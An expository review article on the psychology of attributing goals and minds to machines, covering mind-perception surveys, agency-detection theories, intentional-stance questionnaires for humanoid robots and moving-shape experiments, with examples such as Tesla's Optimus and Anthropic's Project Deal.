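# Agency detection, faces and eyes in how people attribute goals to machines

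## What it means to attribute a goal to a machine

Attributing a goal to a machine means explaining or predicting its behaviour by an outcome it is working towards. People do this with cars that will not start, robot vacuum cleaners and chatbots, and psychologists have spent decades studying why. Features such as eyes, a human shape or fluent speech can lead people to attribute goals to a machine, though these features may not reflect what it can do.

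In October 2024 Tesla showed prototypes of its humanoid robot, Optimus, to invited guests near Los Angeles. The robots poured drinks, played rock, paper, scissors and spent part of the evening "waving at people", according to Inquirer's *Optimus bots take the stage in Tesla’s ‘We, Robot’ event*. Tesla employees in another location ran many of these exchanges by remote control, according to unnamed insiders in The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), although the robots walked without help. The investor Gene Munster, who attended, later described himself as "fooled". In December 2025 an Optimus in Miami knocked over some water bottles, lifted both hands towards its head and fell backwards. Some viewers guessed that it was copying an operator taking off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that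 it was unclear whether the robots still relied on human help.

That same month Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, let Claude haggle for 69 of its employees, an experiment it described in *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents (programs that act on their own) then posted listings, made offers and closed sales in an office chat channel without human intervention. In the market whose deals counted, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets, the researchers secretly gave some employees a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

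Neither case settles much about goal attribution. The guests who sensed an agent behind Optimus were partly right, because a Tesla employee was behind it. The Anthropic staff knew that software was bargaining for them. They did not notice how much better some agents pursued their aims than others, and the survey questions Anthropic reported were about fairness and satisfaction, not goals. The agents also had some human touches. One wrote as a cowboy down on his luck, at its owner's request.

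### The claim and its four parts

The suspicion that such cases raise is that people attribute too few goals and too little threat to faceless software, and too many goals and too much threat to humanoid bodies. Faceless software means a program that people meet without a face or body, such as a trading system or a coding agent. A humanoid robot has a head, torso and limbs arranged like a person's. Though it sounds like one idea, the claim makes four separate assertions:

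- People credit faceless software with less goal-directedness than its behaviour warrants.
- People judge faceless software less dangerous than it is.
- People credit humanoid robots with more goal-directedness than their behaviour warrants.
- People judge humanoid robots more dangerous than they are.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, people might understand that a trading program pursues profit and still underestimate the damage it could do.

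Each assertion also compares a judgement with a standard, which is harder to test than a comparison between two machines. The closest research compares machines with each other. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 studies and found that people tend to attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, though socially interactive behaviour appears to change the pattern. One would expect this ordering if the claim were true, but equally if people underrated both computers and robots, or judged both correctly. Measuring what people attribute to a machine does not establish what its behaviour warrants.

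The standard for the two assertions about goals is goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained and predicted by its steering towards some outcome. One of the Claude agents, instructed to find a bicycle, offered $55 against an asking price of about $75 and settled at $65. Its messages varied with the seller's replies, but the aim of buying the bicycle explains them all. A thermostat is much less goal-directed, with one outcome and one means of reaching it. The definition doesn't require the system to feel anything or resemble a person. It is close to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which is predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Over-attribution means crediting a system with more goal-directedness than its behaviour warrants, and under-attribution means crediting it with less.

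Attributing a goal to a machine is narrower than anthropomorphism, which is attributing human characteristics, especially mental states, to something that is not human. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines the term for AI so that it applies whether or not the machine has the characteristic. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) distinguishes anthropomorphism, which covers all sorts of human traits, from the intentional stance, which is only a strategy for predicting and explaining behaviour. Someone who thinks that a chess program is trying to trap the queen need not find the program humanlike in any other way.

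Mind perception is judging what mental capacities an entity has, whether or not the judgment is correct. Agency detection is more basic. It is registering that something in the surroundings is an agent, often from slight evidence. A person who hears a creak in the attic and thinks somebody is up there has detected an agent, rightly or wrongly, before attributing any particular goal to it. The creak is a cue, an observable feature that prompts people to see an agent.

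### How people sort minds

Much of the research on mind perception uses terms from one short paper, *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007). Gray, Gray and Wegner ran online surveys about 13 characters: a fetus, an infant, a young girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, the respondent, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one question, usually about one of 18 mental capacities, and the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on it. For example, respondents judged whether a girl of five is more or less able to feel pain than a chimpanzee.

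The researchers averaged each character's scores on each capacity across 2,399 completed surveys. They then used principal components analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying dimensions that can reproduce the correlations among many measurements, and found two. They called one experience, the perceived capacity to feel, which includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other items. They called the other agency, the perceived capacity to plan, pursue goals and control oneself, which also includes morality, memory, emotion recognition, communication and thought.

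Experience explained 88% of the variance across the 18 capacities (15.85 of 18 units), and agency explained 8% (1.46 units). So characters that ranked high on one capacity mostly ranked high on the rest, and the evidence for a second dimension comes from the exceptions. Respondents saw God as having much agency and little experience. Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007) explains that they saw the infant the other way round. Ordinary adults were high on both dimensions, and the dead woman was low on both. Kismet was very low on experience and middling on agency.

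The distinction between agency and experience became influential because it correlated with moral judgements. Across the characters, ratings of how much each one would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Ratings of how painful it would be to harm each character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency.

For questions about machines, though, the survey has two drawbacks. First, its only machine was Kismet, which Gray and colleagues described to respondents as a "sociable" robot that communicates through gaze, facial expression and posture, so the survey offers no comparison with a faceless program. Second, agency in this sense is not the same as having goals. The closest item, planning, asked who was more capable of "making plans and working toward goal". Its loading, meaning its correlation with the dimension, was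 0.82 on agency but also 0.55 on experience. Desire, which the survey worded as longing or hoping for things, loaded more on experience (0.76) than on agency (0.64). The everyday remark that a machine "wants" something therefore involves both dimensions.

Other psychologists doubt that there are only two dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, objected that comparing characters on one capacity at a time reveals how people rank beings but little about which capacities they think belong together. They instead had each participant rate a single character, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities (in one of the four studies, each participant rated both). The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers called body, heart and mind. When they used the older method, they found the original two dimensions, so the disagreement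 comes largely from asking people different questions. Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, also found three dimensions after widening the pool of items. The original agency dimension split into two, one covering moral judgement and self-control, and the other covering perceiving, learning about and acting on the world.

The models differ on exactly the point that matters here, which is where goals belong:

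| Model | Dimensions | Where the items about goals fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Experience; agency | Planning under agency, desire under experience |
| Weisman and colleagues | Body; heart; mind | Working toward a goal under mind, desires under body, intentions spread over all three |
| Malle | Affect; moral and mental regulation; reality interaction | Planning and setting goals under moral and mental regulation |

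Some of this may be due to wording, since "setting" a goal suggests self-government and "working toward" one suggests action. But this still means that an overall agency score measures goal attribution only indirectly. A robot could score low because people think it cannot tell right from wrong, even if they are sure it pursues goals.

### Goals, feelings and danger

People can attribute a goal to something without attributing feelings to it, and most seem to lean that way about AI. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) recruited participants at fairs, shops, campus centres and a museum, and asked what they believed about AI before they talked to a chatbot. On a seven-point scale, their ratings averaged 4.24 for agency and 2.31 for experience. Respondents to the 2007 survey saw the infant in the opposite way, as having feelings but hardly any plans.

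Being dangerous is different from having goals or feelings. Black ice is dangerous and has neither. The difference is easy to miss with software, because two people can give a trading program the same high danger rating, one because it might malfunction and the other because it might pursue profit at any cost. Only the second person has attributed a goal to it. People can also attribute a goal to a machine without considering it dangerous, since an agent that pursues its user's goals can seem helpful. When Anthropic asked employees about an agent that had bargained for them, 46% said they would pay for one like it.

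How threatening a machine seems may thus depend less on how goal-directed people think it is than on what they think its goals are. An experiment in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* fits this. Participants distrusted robots after reading, for example, that the robot reports children to the secret police, but trusted the same robots after reading that the robot teaches social skills to people with autism. A neutral robot face also looked more negative to participants after they read bad information about the robot, though the robot itself had not changed. Studies of mind perception are therefore not enough evidence for the two assertions about threat. The 2007 survey, for example, included a question about deserved punishment but none about danger.

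### Four kinds of measure

Nobody can observe an attribution directly, so researchers infer it from ratings, choices, reaction times or brain activity.

Ratings are the most common measure. Some questionnaires ask directly whether a robot can plan or feel, while others are less direct. In one that Schellen and Wykowska describe, participants see photographs of the humanoid robot iCub looking at three coins and choose whether iCub thinks it deserves more or is counting. Ratings are easy to collect, and researchers can use them to ask about goals specifically. But they capture what people conclude on reflection, often about a machine they have seen only in a picture.

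Evidence from people's choices comes mostly from economic games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can punish an unfair offer by refusing it, so that neither gets anything. Schellen and Wykowska report that people cooperate less readily with a computer in the prisoner's dilemma and do not punish it in the ultimatum game. These choices have the advantage that players have something at stake, but they are ambiguous. A player who accepts a computer's unfair offer may believe that it has no goals, or may simply see no point in punishing something that cannot feel the loss.

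Researchers use reaction times to try to detect associations that people do not report. In an implicit association test, participants sort words or pictures with two keys as fast as they can, and they are quicker when two categories they associate share a key. If they were quicker when chatbots and consciousness shared a key, that would be evidence that they associate the two. It would be weaker evidence that they believe chatbots are conscious, since films and advertisements could create the same association in someone who thinks the idea absurd.

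Brain studies measure activity in regions that people use when they think about other minds. In one study that Schellen and Wykowska cite, these regions were more active when participants believed that a person was controlling a robotic avatar than when they believed that the same avatar's actions were preprogrammed. This method doesn't require participants to introspect. But activity in these regions shows only that someone was probably thinking about a mind, not what they concluded about it.

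These methods do give conflicting answers, and Thellman and colleagues trace conflicts in the robot literature to the difference between self-report and behavioural or brain data. *The robotic mentalist* summarises earlier work suggesting that people's automatic responses to robots and humans may be quite similar, with most of the differences arising when people judge deliberately. Złotowski and colleagues suggest that people who treat a machine as a social being but deny seeing anything human in it may find the admission embarrassing, may be unaware of what they are doing, or both. They also mention an older view that treating a gadget socially is independent of anthropomorphizing it, which would leave nothing to explain. If that view is right, choices and reaction times can reflect social habits without any attribution of goals, and ratings deserve more trust than their critics allow.

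The question is especially hard to settle for chatbots. Studies of whether people attribute consciousness to AI have relied entirely on self-report, according to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026). A user who sincerely denies that a chatbot is conscious may still feel guilty after insulting it, but those studies would record only the denial.

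## Theories of why people see agents where there may be none

Someone who hears a creak in the attic and thinks of a burglar is usually wrong. Psychologists and anthropologists have several explanations for this mistake, most of them devised to explain belief in gods and ghosts rather than reactions to machines. One is that people are quick to see agents everywhere. If so, they should overrate humanoid robots, but it is unclear why they would underrate software. Another is that people look for agents to explain what they cannot otherwise predict, in which case they should attribute goals to a baffling program whether or not it has a face.

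### The cost of missing a predator

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993), argued that perception is a kind of bet. A walker in the woods who sees a dark shape that could be a bear or a boulder is better off assuming it is a bear. If it is a boulder, the walker has lost only a little time, whereas mistaking a bear for a boulder could be fatal.

The psychologist Justin Barrett extended this argument to agents of every kind, including predators and prey. In 2000 he proposed that people evolved a mechanism that registers an agent on slight evidence. It is now usually called the hypersensitive (or hyperactive) agency detection device. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) explain in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* that, in Barrett's account, the mechanism first detects an agent, and people then use their ordinary ability to reason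 about minds to attribute beliefs and desires to it.

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of deciding whether a faint signal is present, makes the argument exact. Suppose an observer notices a cue and must either report an agent or stay silent. A report is costly if there is no agent (a false alarm), and silence is costly if there is one (a miss). To keep the expected cost as low as possible, the observer should report an agent when the chance of an agent times the cost of a miss exceeds the chance of no agent times the cost of a false alarm. Bayes' rule, which converts the chance of an agent before the cue into the chance after it, turns this into a condition on the cue:

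P(cue given agent) / P(cue given no agent) > (cost of false alarm / cost of miss) × (1 − p) / p

Here p is the prior probability, the chance of an agent before the observer notices the cue. The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the cue is with an agent than without one. A ratio of 1 means the cue is no evidence either way. The right side is the threshold the ratio must exceed.

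To illustrate with invented numbers, let p be 0.05. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 19, so the observer should report an agent only if the cue is more than 19 times as likely with an agent as without one. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.19, and the observer should report an agent even when the cue is mild evidence against one. Over 100 cues that are equally likely with or without an agent, this observer would on average raise 95 false alarms, each doing one unit of harm, and avoid five misses that would have done 500 units in total.

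Now suppose the observer meets a computer program. In nature, the absence of a face and of movement is good evidence that no agent is there, since boulders have neither and most animals have both. Suppose the ratio for this absence is 0.1. That is below the threshold of 0.19, so an observer who applies it to software will dismiss every program, including those that pursue goals. But almost all programs lack a face, whether or not they pursue goals. If the absence therefore isn't evidence either way, the ratio is 1, which is above the threshold, and the observer should report an agent.

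A humanoid robot can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose that in nature, agents are 50 times as likely as other things to have eyes and moving limbs. An observer who uses that ratio will raise the probability of an agent from 5% to 72% on seeing these features. But if manufacturers put eyes and limbs on remote-controlled puppets as readily as on capable machines, the ratio should be 1 and the probability should stay at 5%. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the observer should report an agent at either probability, and is merely overconfident. If the two errors are equally bad, the observer reports an agent that the evidence does not support. An observer tuned to animals can therefore miss agents in software and see too many in humanoids. The two halves of the claim are thus compatible, but these invented numbers are not evidence for either.

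The rule is also about what to do, which can differ from what to believe. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one. In the software example, the observer should act as if an agent were present while thinking that there probably isn't one. Maij and colleagues point out that anyone for whom missing an agent is worse than a false alarm should lean towards "agent" to get the best expected result, so the lean alone would not reveal a bias in perception.

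### Tests of the hypersensitive detector

If Barrett is right, people should make the most false detections in situations that are both ambiguous and frightening. Maij and colleagues tested this in six experiments with 233 people, most of them students. In four experiments, participants watched two-second clips of moving white dots and judged whether 12 of the dots traced the joints of a walking person. Half of the clips contained a walker, and the rest contained the same 12 moving dots in scrambled positions. Every clip also had 48 to 192 extra dots as visual noise. To make participants feel threatened, the researchers showed them pictures of snakes and guns or played them unnerving classical music. In a fifth experiment, participants listened for voices in white noise while exploring a dark basement in virtual reality. In the sixth, they judged whether geometric shapes were moving intentionally.

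None of these threats made participants significantly more likely to report an agent. In the tasks with walkers and voices, participants leaned towards answering that nobody was there, though they still reported agents in 26.1% of the trials that had none. They leaned slightly towards seeing intentions only in the task with shapes. They called 55.1% of the random movements intentional, but only 10.3% of the movements in which shapes bounced off each other and the walls like physical objects.

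The frights were fairly mild, which weakens the result. Participants in the virtual basement rated their anxiety at 2.82 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.80 in a virtual desert. Participants in one of the picture experiments found snakes and guns no more alarming than the comparison pictures, which included a dirty toilet and a cockroach. The threats also had nothing to do with the task, since a photograph of a snake gives nobody a reason to think that a walker hidden among dots is dangerous.

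Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, removed this last weakness. They asked 199 people to explore a foggy virtual forest and press a button whenever they perceived a being, though the forest contained none. They told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, but led both to expect the same number. They could not confirm that people make more false detections when they expect the agents to be dangerous. They also mention two earlier sets of studies that did find an effect of threat, but the threat in those studies, as in the experiments by Maij and colleagues, was unrelated to the task.

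Expectations have a clearer effect than perceived danger. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, gave 74 people a similar task with walkers and dots. They told one group that each clip had a 75% chance of containing a walker and told the other group 25%, although the true figure was 50% for both. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold rule gives the first group a threshold of one third and the second a threshold of three. As the rule predicts, the first group answered "yes" more readily. The gap between the groups grew from 0.79 standard deviations with 24 extra dots to 1.55 with 192. This is also consistent with the rule, because an observer with a poor view relies mostly on the prior. Szymanek, Homan and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of expectations and sensory unreliability on voice detection*, found the same pattern for voices in noise.

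It is less clear that expectations changed what participants saw, because someone who believes that three quarters of the clips contain a walker may sensibly guess "yes" without seeing one. Participants were probably not trying to please the researchers, since the effect did not appear among the 26 who worked out the study's purpose before it was half over.

These results fit an alternative theory from Andersen (2019), who argues that most false detections come from a strong prior expectation of agents combined with unreliable input. On this view, the brain needs no dedicated agent detector because it weighs all sorts of expectations against evidence in the same way. A person who thinks a forest is haunted will see more ghosts there on a foggy night than a sceptic will, even if neither has an inherited tendency to see agents.

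Changing the prior has shifted people's answers as the rule predicts, but attempts to change how much a miss matters mostly have not. These results don't rule out a detector that adjusts to real stakes, because participants who missed a hostile being in the virtual forest came to no harm. They do count against a detector that is always biased towards reporting an agent. When half the clips contain a walker and neither mistake has consequences, the threshold is 1 and an ideal observer favours neither answer. A biased detector should have made participants lean towards "yes", but they leaned towards "no".

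Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, go further and conclude that no evidence supporting the hypersensitive detector has appeared in almost 30 years. That is a little too strong, given the earlier positive results on threat, but the hypothesis is a weak basis for any claim about robots. Barrett's mechanism is also meant to settle whether anybody is there, a question that seldom arises with robots. Someone facing a humanoid robot knows that something is there and has to work out what, if anything, it is trying to do.

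In the threat experiments, when shapes moved intentionally, participants who heard unnerving music rated the shapes' intentions as more negative than those who heard neutral music did (7.02 compared with 6.56 on a nine-point scale). However, they were no more inclined to see intentions. If the same holds for machines, a frightening setting might lead people to think worse of a robot's goals without leading them to attribute more goals to it.

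### Minds as explanations

As an alternative to the detector, Willard and Russell-Wilks suggest that people attribute minds when they want to explain something important and have no simpler explanation. They regard this as a slow, effortful process rather than a reflex. Their main example is the weather, which people all over the world have explained by the moods of gods and spirits even though it has no face or body. Thinking of a storm as angry helps people make sense of it and suggests a response, since they may be able to placate whoever is angry.

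This proposal builds on a theory of anthropomorphism that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo published in 2007. They identified three factors that make people more likely to see something as humanlike: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much people want to understand and predict the thing, and how much they want company. Each factor has implications for the contrast between software and humanoids, though the theory was not designed around it.

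Knowledge about humans comes readily to mind because people only know what it is like to be human. A humanoid robot's head and hands should call up this knowledge, while a trading program should not. This factor therefore supports both halves of the claim. Chatbots are a large exception, because they have no body but they converse, which until recently only humans did.

The wish to understand and predict, by contrast, should be strongest when something important behaves unexpectedly. An opaque program that suddenly sells all of its owner's shares gives the owner more reason to look for a motive than a humanoid that waves at every visitor in the same way. Based on this factor alone, people should attribute more goals to the program than to the humanoid, just as they attribute goals to the storm.

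People can, however, explain a program's behavior as a fault instead of attributing it to an agent. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, people in China gave up rainmaking rituals because they came to see rain as a physical process, not because anyone had shown that the rituals failed. Someone who can say "it's a bug" may likewise feel no need to look for a motive, even if the program was pursuing a goal. But people can also accept both kinds of explanation. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard recorded a case in which a granary collapsed on some Azande. They knew that termites had weakened it, but they still blamed witchcraft because termites did not explain why it fell on those people at that moment. Similarly, a trader who knows that a program has a fault may still feel that it is trying to harm them.

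The third factor, the wish for company, should matter for machines that can provide it. It predicts that lonely people will see more humanity in a companion robot or a chatbot, but little about how they will see a trading program. It also doesn't explain well why people perceive threats, since wanting company gives them little reason to imagine hostility.

So the theory supports the claim only where the first factor outweighs the second. It predicts that people will attribute few goals to a silent program that works predictably and many to a humanoid. It gives no reason to expect people to attribute too few goals to a program that talks or that behaves in ways its users cannot explain.

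### The intentional stance

Dennett's theory of the intentional stance is meant to explain why attributing beliefs and desires so often works, whereas the theories so far are meant to explain a mistake, or at least a leap beyond the evidence. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues, 2019) describes it alongside Dennett's two alternatives, the physical stance and the design stance. A chemist takes the physical stance when they use the laws of physics to predict how molecules will behave. A driver takes the design stance when they expect the car to slow down as they press the brake, because its makers built it to do that. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

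Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that turns towards the kitchen when its battery light comes on. Its owner may suppose that it wants to recharge and believes its docking station is in the kitchen. If the owner remembers leaving a bin in front of the docking station, they can predict that the robot will be blocked and move the bin. This prediction is useful even if the robot has no beliefs.

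This suggests a practical test for over-attribution: whether the intentional stance predicts a machine's behaviour better than the alternatives do. It doesn't for a robot that repeats a fixed routine, because anyone who knows the routine can predict every move. But it may be the only method available to users who cannot follow a program's workings. For example, a user who cannot read a coding agent's internal calculations can still predict that it will keep changing the code until the tests pass.

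Marchesi and colleagues built a questionnaire called InStance to measure whether people take this stance towards iCub, the humanoid robot in the question about the three coins. It has 34 scenarios, each with three photographs of iCub doing something such as grasping, pointing or looking. Participants move a slider between a mentalistic explanation, which refers to mental states such as desire or curiosity, and a mechanistic one, which refers to things such as calibration. In one scenario, iCub leans over during a card game while its opponent is looking away. The two explanations are that it was trying to cheat and that it lost its balance for a moment.

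The researchers scored each answer from 0 (completely mechanistic) to 100 (completely mentalistic). The mean across 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, somewhat on the mechanistic side. Averages varied widely between scenarios, from 10.07 to 78.16, and also between people. Of the 89 participants who had no experience with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. These participants also tended to move the slider well to one side instead of leaving it near the middle.

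Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards a humanoid robot, partly because the mean score was significantly above 0. That is an easy standard to meet, since a sample would average 0 only if everyone chose the most mechanistic answer every time. The wide spread between scenarios is better evidence. But the questionnaire cannot show whether iCub's body influenced the answers, because it did not include a faceless machine for comparison. The researchers explain that they could not have included one, since many of the mentalistic sentences refer to where iCub is looking or to its surprise, and would make no sense for a machine without eyes.

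The scene seems to affect how purposeful a robot looks, even when its body stays the same. In *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, researchers gave the same scenarios to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that fitted together best statistically. The mean score was 50.78 for scenes in which iCub was with a person and 30.62 for scenes in which it was alone. Marchesi and colleagues had reported no difference between the two kinds of scene, based on a principal components analysis, but their item scores average about 50 for the 13 scenes with people and 35 for the other 21. The activities also differ between the two kinds of scene, so this does not prove that a person's presence makes iCub seem more purposeful. It does show how much an average for "a humanoid" depends on which photographs the researchers choose.

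The French study also partly tests the idea that people attribute minds in order to understand and predict. Participants with a high need for closure, who dislike ambiguity and want definite answers, chose more mentalistic explanations, as the theory predicts. So did participants who enjoy thinking hard, although the study's introduction predicts the opposite for them, on the grounds that more effort should lead people to the more accurate mechanistic account. Thinking of a motive for a robot may also take some effort, as Willard and Russell-Wilks would expect.

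### What the questionnaires leave out

Datteri objects that InStance and similar questionnaires measure only half of the intentional stance. The stance involves attributing mental states to a system and also assuming that it will act rationally on them. The assumption of rationality generates the predictions. A pedestrian may think that a self-driving car wants to avoid hitting people, but their decision to step into the road depends on whether they expect the car to act sensibly on that desire. Similarly, a participant who says that iCub was trying to cheat has not said whether they expect it to cheat competently.

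People can also treat a system as rational without attributing mental states to it. Datteri describes an approach called rational analysis, in which a researcher specifies a system's goal, environment and computational limits, then derives the behaviour that would best serve that goal.

Someone who says that a trading program "maximises profit" has attributed a goal to it and may predict its behaviour very well, yet that answer could count as mechanistic on a scale like the one in InStance. Low scores for software on such a scale would therefore be poor evidence that people attribute too few goals to software.

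Datteri also doubts that the two ends of the slider are true opposites. "iCub tracked the girl's hand movements" counts as mechanistic, but tracking something arguably requires an internal representation of its location, which is close to a mental state. A person can also think that a robot has beliefs and desires that drive its behaviour in a fixed, machinelike way. To address the missing half, Datteri suggests adapting an experiment designed for infants, which tests whether viewers are surprised when a moving object takes a needlessly long route. Such a test could in principle include faceless machines, because it measures expectations about behaviour and does not depend on sentences about gaze or surprise.

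It is also unclear whether people who attribute mental states to a robot think those states are real. People say that Donald Duck wants his pancakes back without believing that he exists. In a pilot study in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) asked 66 people in a Swedish-language survey to choose the statement closest to their own view, first about today's robots and then about what mental states robots could ever have.

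| Do robots have "thoughts and intentions"? | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 4.5% | 18.2% |
| No | 71.2% | 51.5% |
| Don't know | 24.2% | 30.3% |

Most people kept their view on whether robots can, in principle, have thoughts and intentions after considering 15 statements about the nature of thinking. Of the 34 who had first answered "no", 31 did so again. The study used a small convenience sample. Its questions were about robots in general, so it did not compare humanoids with other machines. It also asked about thoughts and intentions together, which left no suitable option for a respondent who thinks that robots have intentions but no thoughts.

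Even so, only three of the 66 said that today's robots have thoughts and intentions. If that is typical, few people over-attribute goals to humanoids because they sincerely believe the machines have minds. People could still expect too much of these robots. A homeowner who is sure that a humanoid has no thoughts may still count on it to notice a pan catching fire and put it out, because a person in the same kitchen would.

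## Experiments with moving shapes

Every scene in the InStance questionnaire shows a humanoid robot. Experiments with moving shapes instead use figures such as triangles, which have no eyes, limbs or voice. Viewers who think a triangle wants something must therefore have got the idea from how it moves or from what the researchers told them.

### Two triangles and a disc

For the classic experiment in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a silent film about two and a half minutes long. They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard and moved them slightly between exposures. The only other figure was a rectangle they called the house, which had a section that opened like a door.

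The large triangle goes into the house. When the small triangle and the disc appear outside, the large triangle comes out and strikes the small one until the small one stands still against a wall. Meanwhile the disc goes into the house. The large triangle follows it in and rushes at it several times, but the disc always moves to another corner before they touch. The small triangle then opens the door, the disc leaves, and the two close the door with the large triangle still inside. The large triangle eventually gets out, follows them twice around the house, and breaks the walls after they leave the screen.

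Heider and Simmel showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

| Viewers | Film | Instructions | Viewers who described living beings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Forward | Write down what happened | 33 |
| 36 | Forward | Interpret the movements as actions of persons, then answer ten questions | 36 |
| 44 | Reversed | Interpret the movements as actions of persons, then answer four of the questions | 42 |

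The first group's descriptions matter most because nobody had told those viewers to think of the shapes as people. Most wrote about people, two wrote about birds, and 19 told a connected story. Thirty-three wrote that the triangles fought and that the large one chased the other two shapes and tried to get out of the house. Saying that it tried to get out attributes a goal to it. The one exception wrote about a triangle entering and leaving a rectangle, but was calling it "he" by the end of her account.

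In the second group, 35 of the 36 viewers described the large triangle with words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully". This is weaker evidence, because the questionnaire had asked them what kind of person the triangle was. It had also asked why the two triangles fought, which implied that they had. The first group's reports show that viewers saw a fight without any such hint, but it is less clear whether they would also have given the triangle a bad character.

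The film also had a plot. Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chases" in their list of scenes, explaining that a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. The experiment therefore shows that people see goals in shapes that someone has moved to look purposeful, but it does not show how often they see goals in ordinary motion. The viewers were also not simply mistaken, because the researchers had moved the large triangle to corner the disc, much as Tesla's remote operators had aims when they made Optimus serve drinks.

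Viewers went well beyond what the film showed. Half of the second group took the disc for a woman and said that two men were fighting over her. One person saw a witch trying to catch two children, and another saw an angry mother whose children had come home late. These viewers agreed about who was pursuing whom but gave different reasons for the pursuit.

The reversed film shows how much the motives viewers attribute to the shapes depend on context. When the chase around the house is played backwards, the small triangle and the disc move behind the large triangle. Of the nine viewers who clearly attributed this movement to one side or the other, four said that the pair was chasing the large triangle, and five said that the large triangle was leading them. Those who saw a chase had mostly decided that the large triangle was timid or had done something wrong. Those who saw it leading interpreted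 it differently, for example as a businessman showing the pair a house to rent or buy.

Later researchers have obtained similar results with other films. About 75 years after the original, Ratajska and colleagues made 32 new colour animations and asked 66 people to write about them. *When shapes are more than shapes* (2023) explains that the animations had plots that went beyond conflict and lasted only 13 to 23 seconds each. Viewers again attributed intentions and emotions to the shapes without being prompted, though how often they did so varied greatly between people and between films. In *Revisiting the Heider and Simmel experiment for social meaning attribution* (2024), participants who watched an animation of shapes in virtual reality appeared to form stronger emotional connections with the shapes than those who watched on a screen.

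### Random motion, goals and mental states

Researchers needed films that differed in a planned way to find out which ones prompt people to see goals. Abell and colleagues (2000) designed 12 short animations of two triangles, which many others have since used. In four of them, the triangles drift and bounce without interacting. In another four, they interact purposefully, as when one follows the other. In the last four, one triangle responds to what the other seems to think or feel, for example by coaxing it out of an enclosure.

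Viewers describe each clip, and researchers score the descriptions from 0, for no deliberate action, to 5, for an action meant to affect another's mental state. *How Do Object Shape, Semantic Cues, and Apparent Velocity Affect the Attribution* (Morales-Bader, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) lists the average scores from five earlier studies. Random clips averaged between 0.12 and 0.47, goal-directed clips between 2.21 and 2.64, and mental-state clips between 2.73 and 3.80. Most of the increase is therefore between random and goal-directed clips, and viewers need to see much less to attribute a goal to a shape than to attribute thoughts about another shape.

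These scores depend on how people word their answers, and someone might write "the triangle wants to get out" only because it is shorter than the alternatives. Eye movements are harder to explain this way. Klein and colleagues (2009) tracked the eyes of people watching the same clips and found that fixations, the pauses between eye movements, lasted longest for mental-state clips and shortest for random ones. Clips with longer fixations also had higher intentionality scores. This suggests that viewers process the three kinds of clip differently before they start to write. But the clips also differ in how much motion they contain, which could affect fixation length. Six rhesus monkeys that watched the clips did not show the human pattern, and the differences they did show disappeared once researchers controlled for motion.

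Morales-Bader and colleagues then showed the original triangles to 46 students and stick figures making the same movements to another 38. Students attributed more intention to the stick figures than to the triangles in the random clips, but less in the mental-state clips. When the researchers presented the triangles as people, with names such as Mr. X, scores rose for random and goal-directed motion but not for mental-state motion.

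The result for random motion fits the claim about humanoids, since a human shape led viewers to see purpose where the movement had none. But the result for mental-state motion goes against the idea that a human shape always adds purpose. The type of movement also mattered more than the shape or the name. This agrees with Rimé and colleagues (1985), who found that viewers described films in emotional terms whether the characters were geometric figures or human silhouettes.

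### Which movements look purposeful

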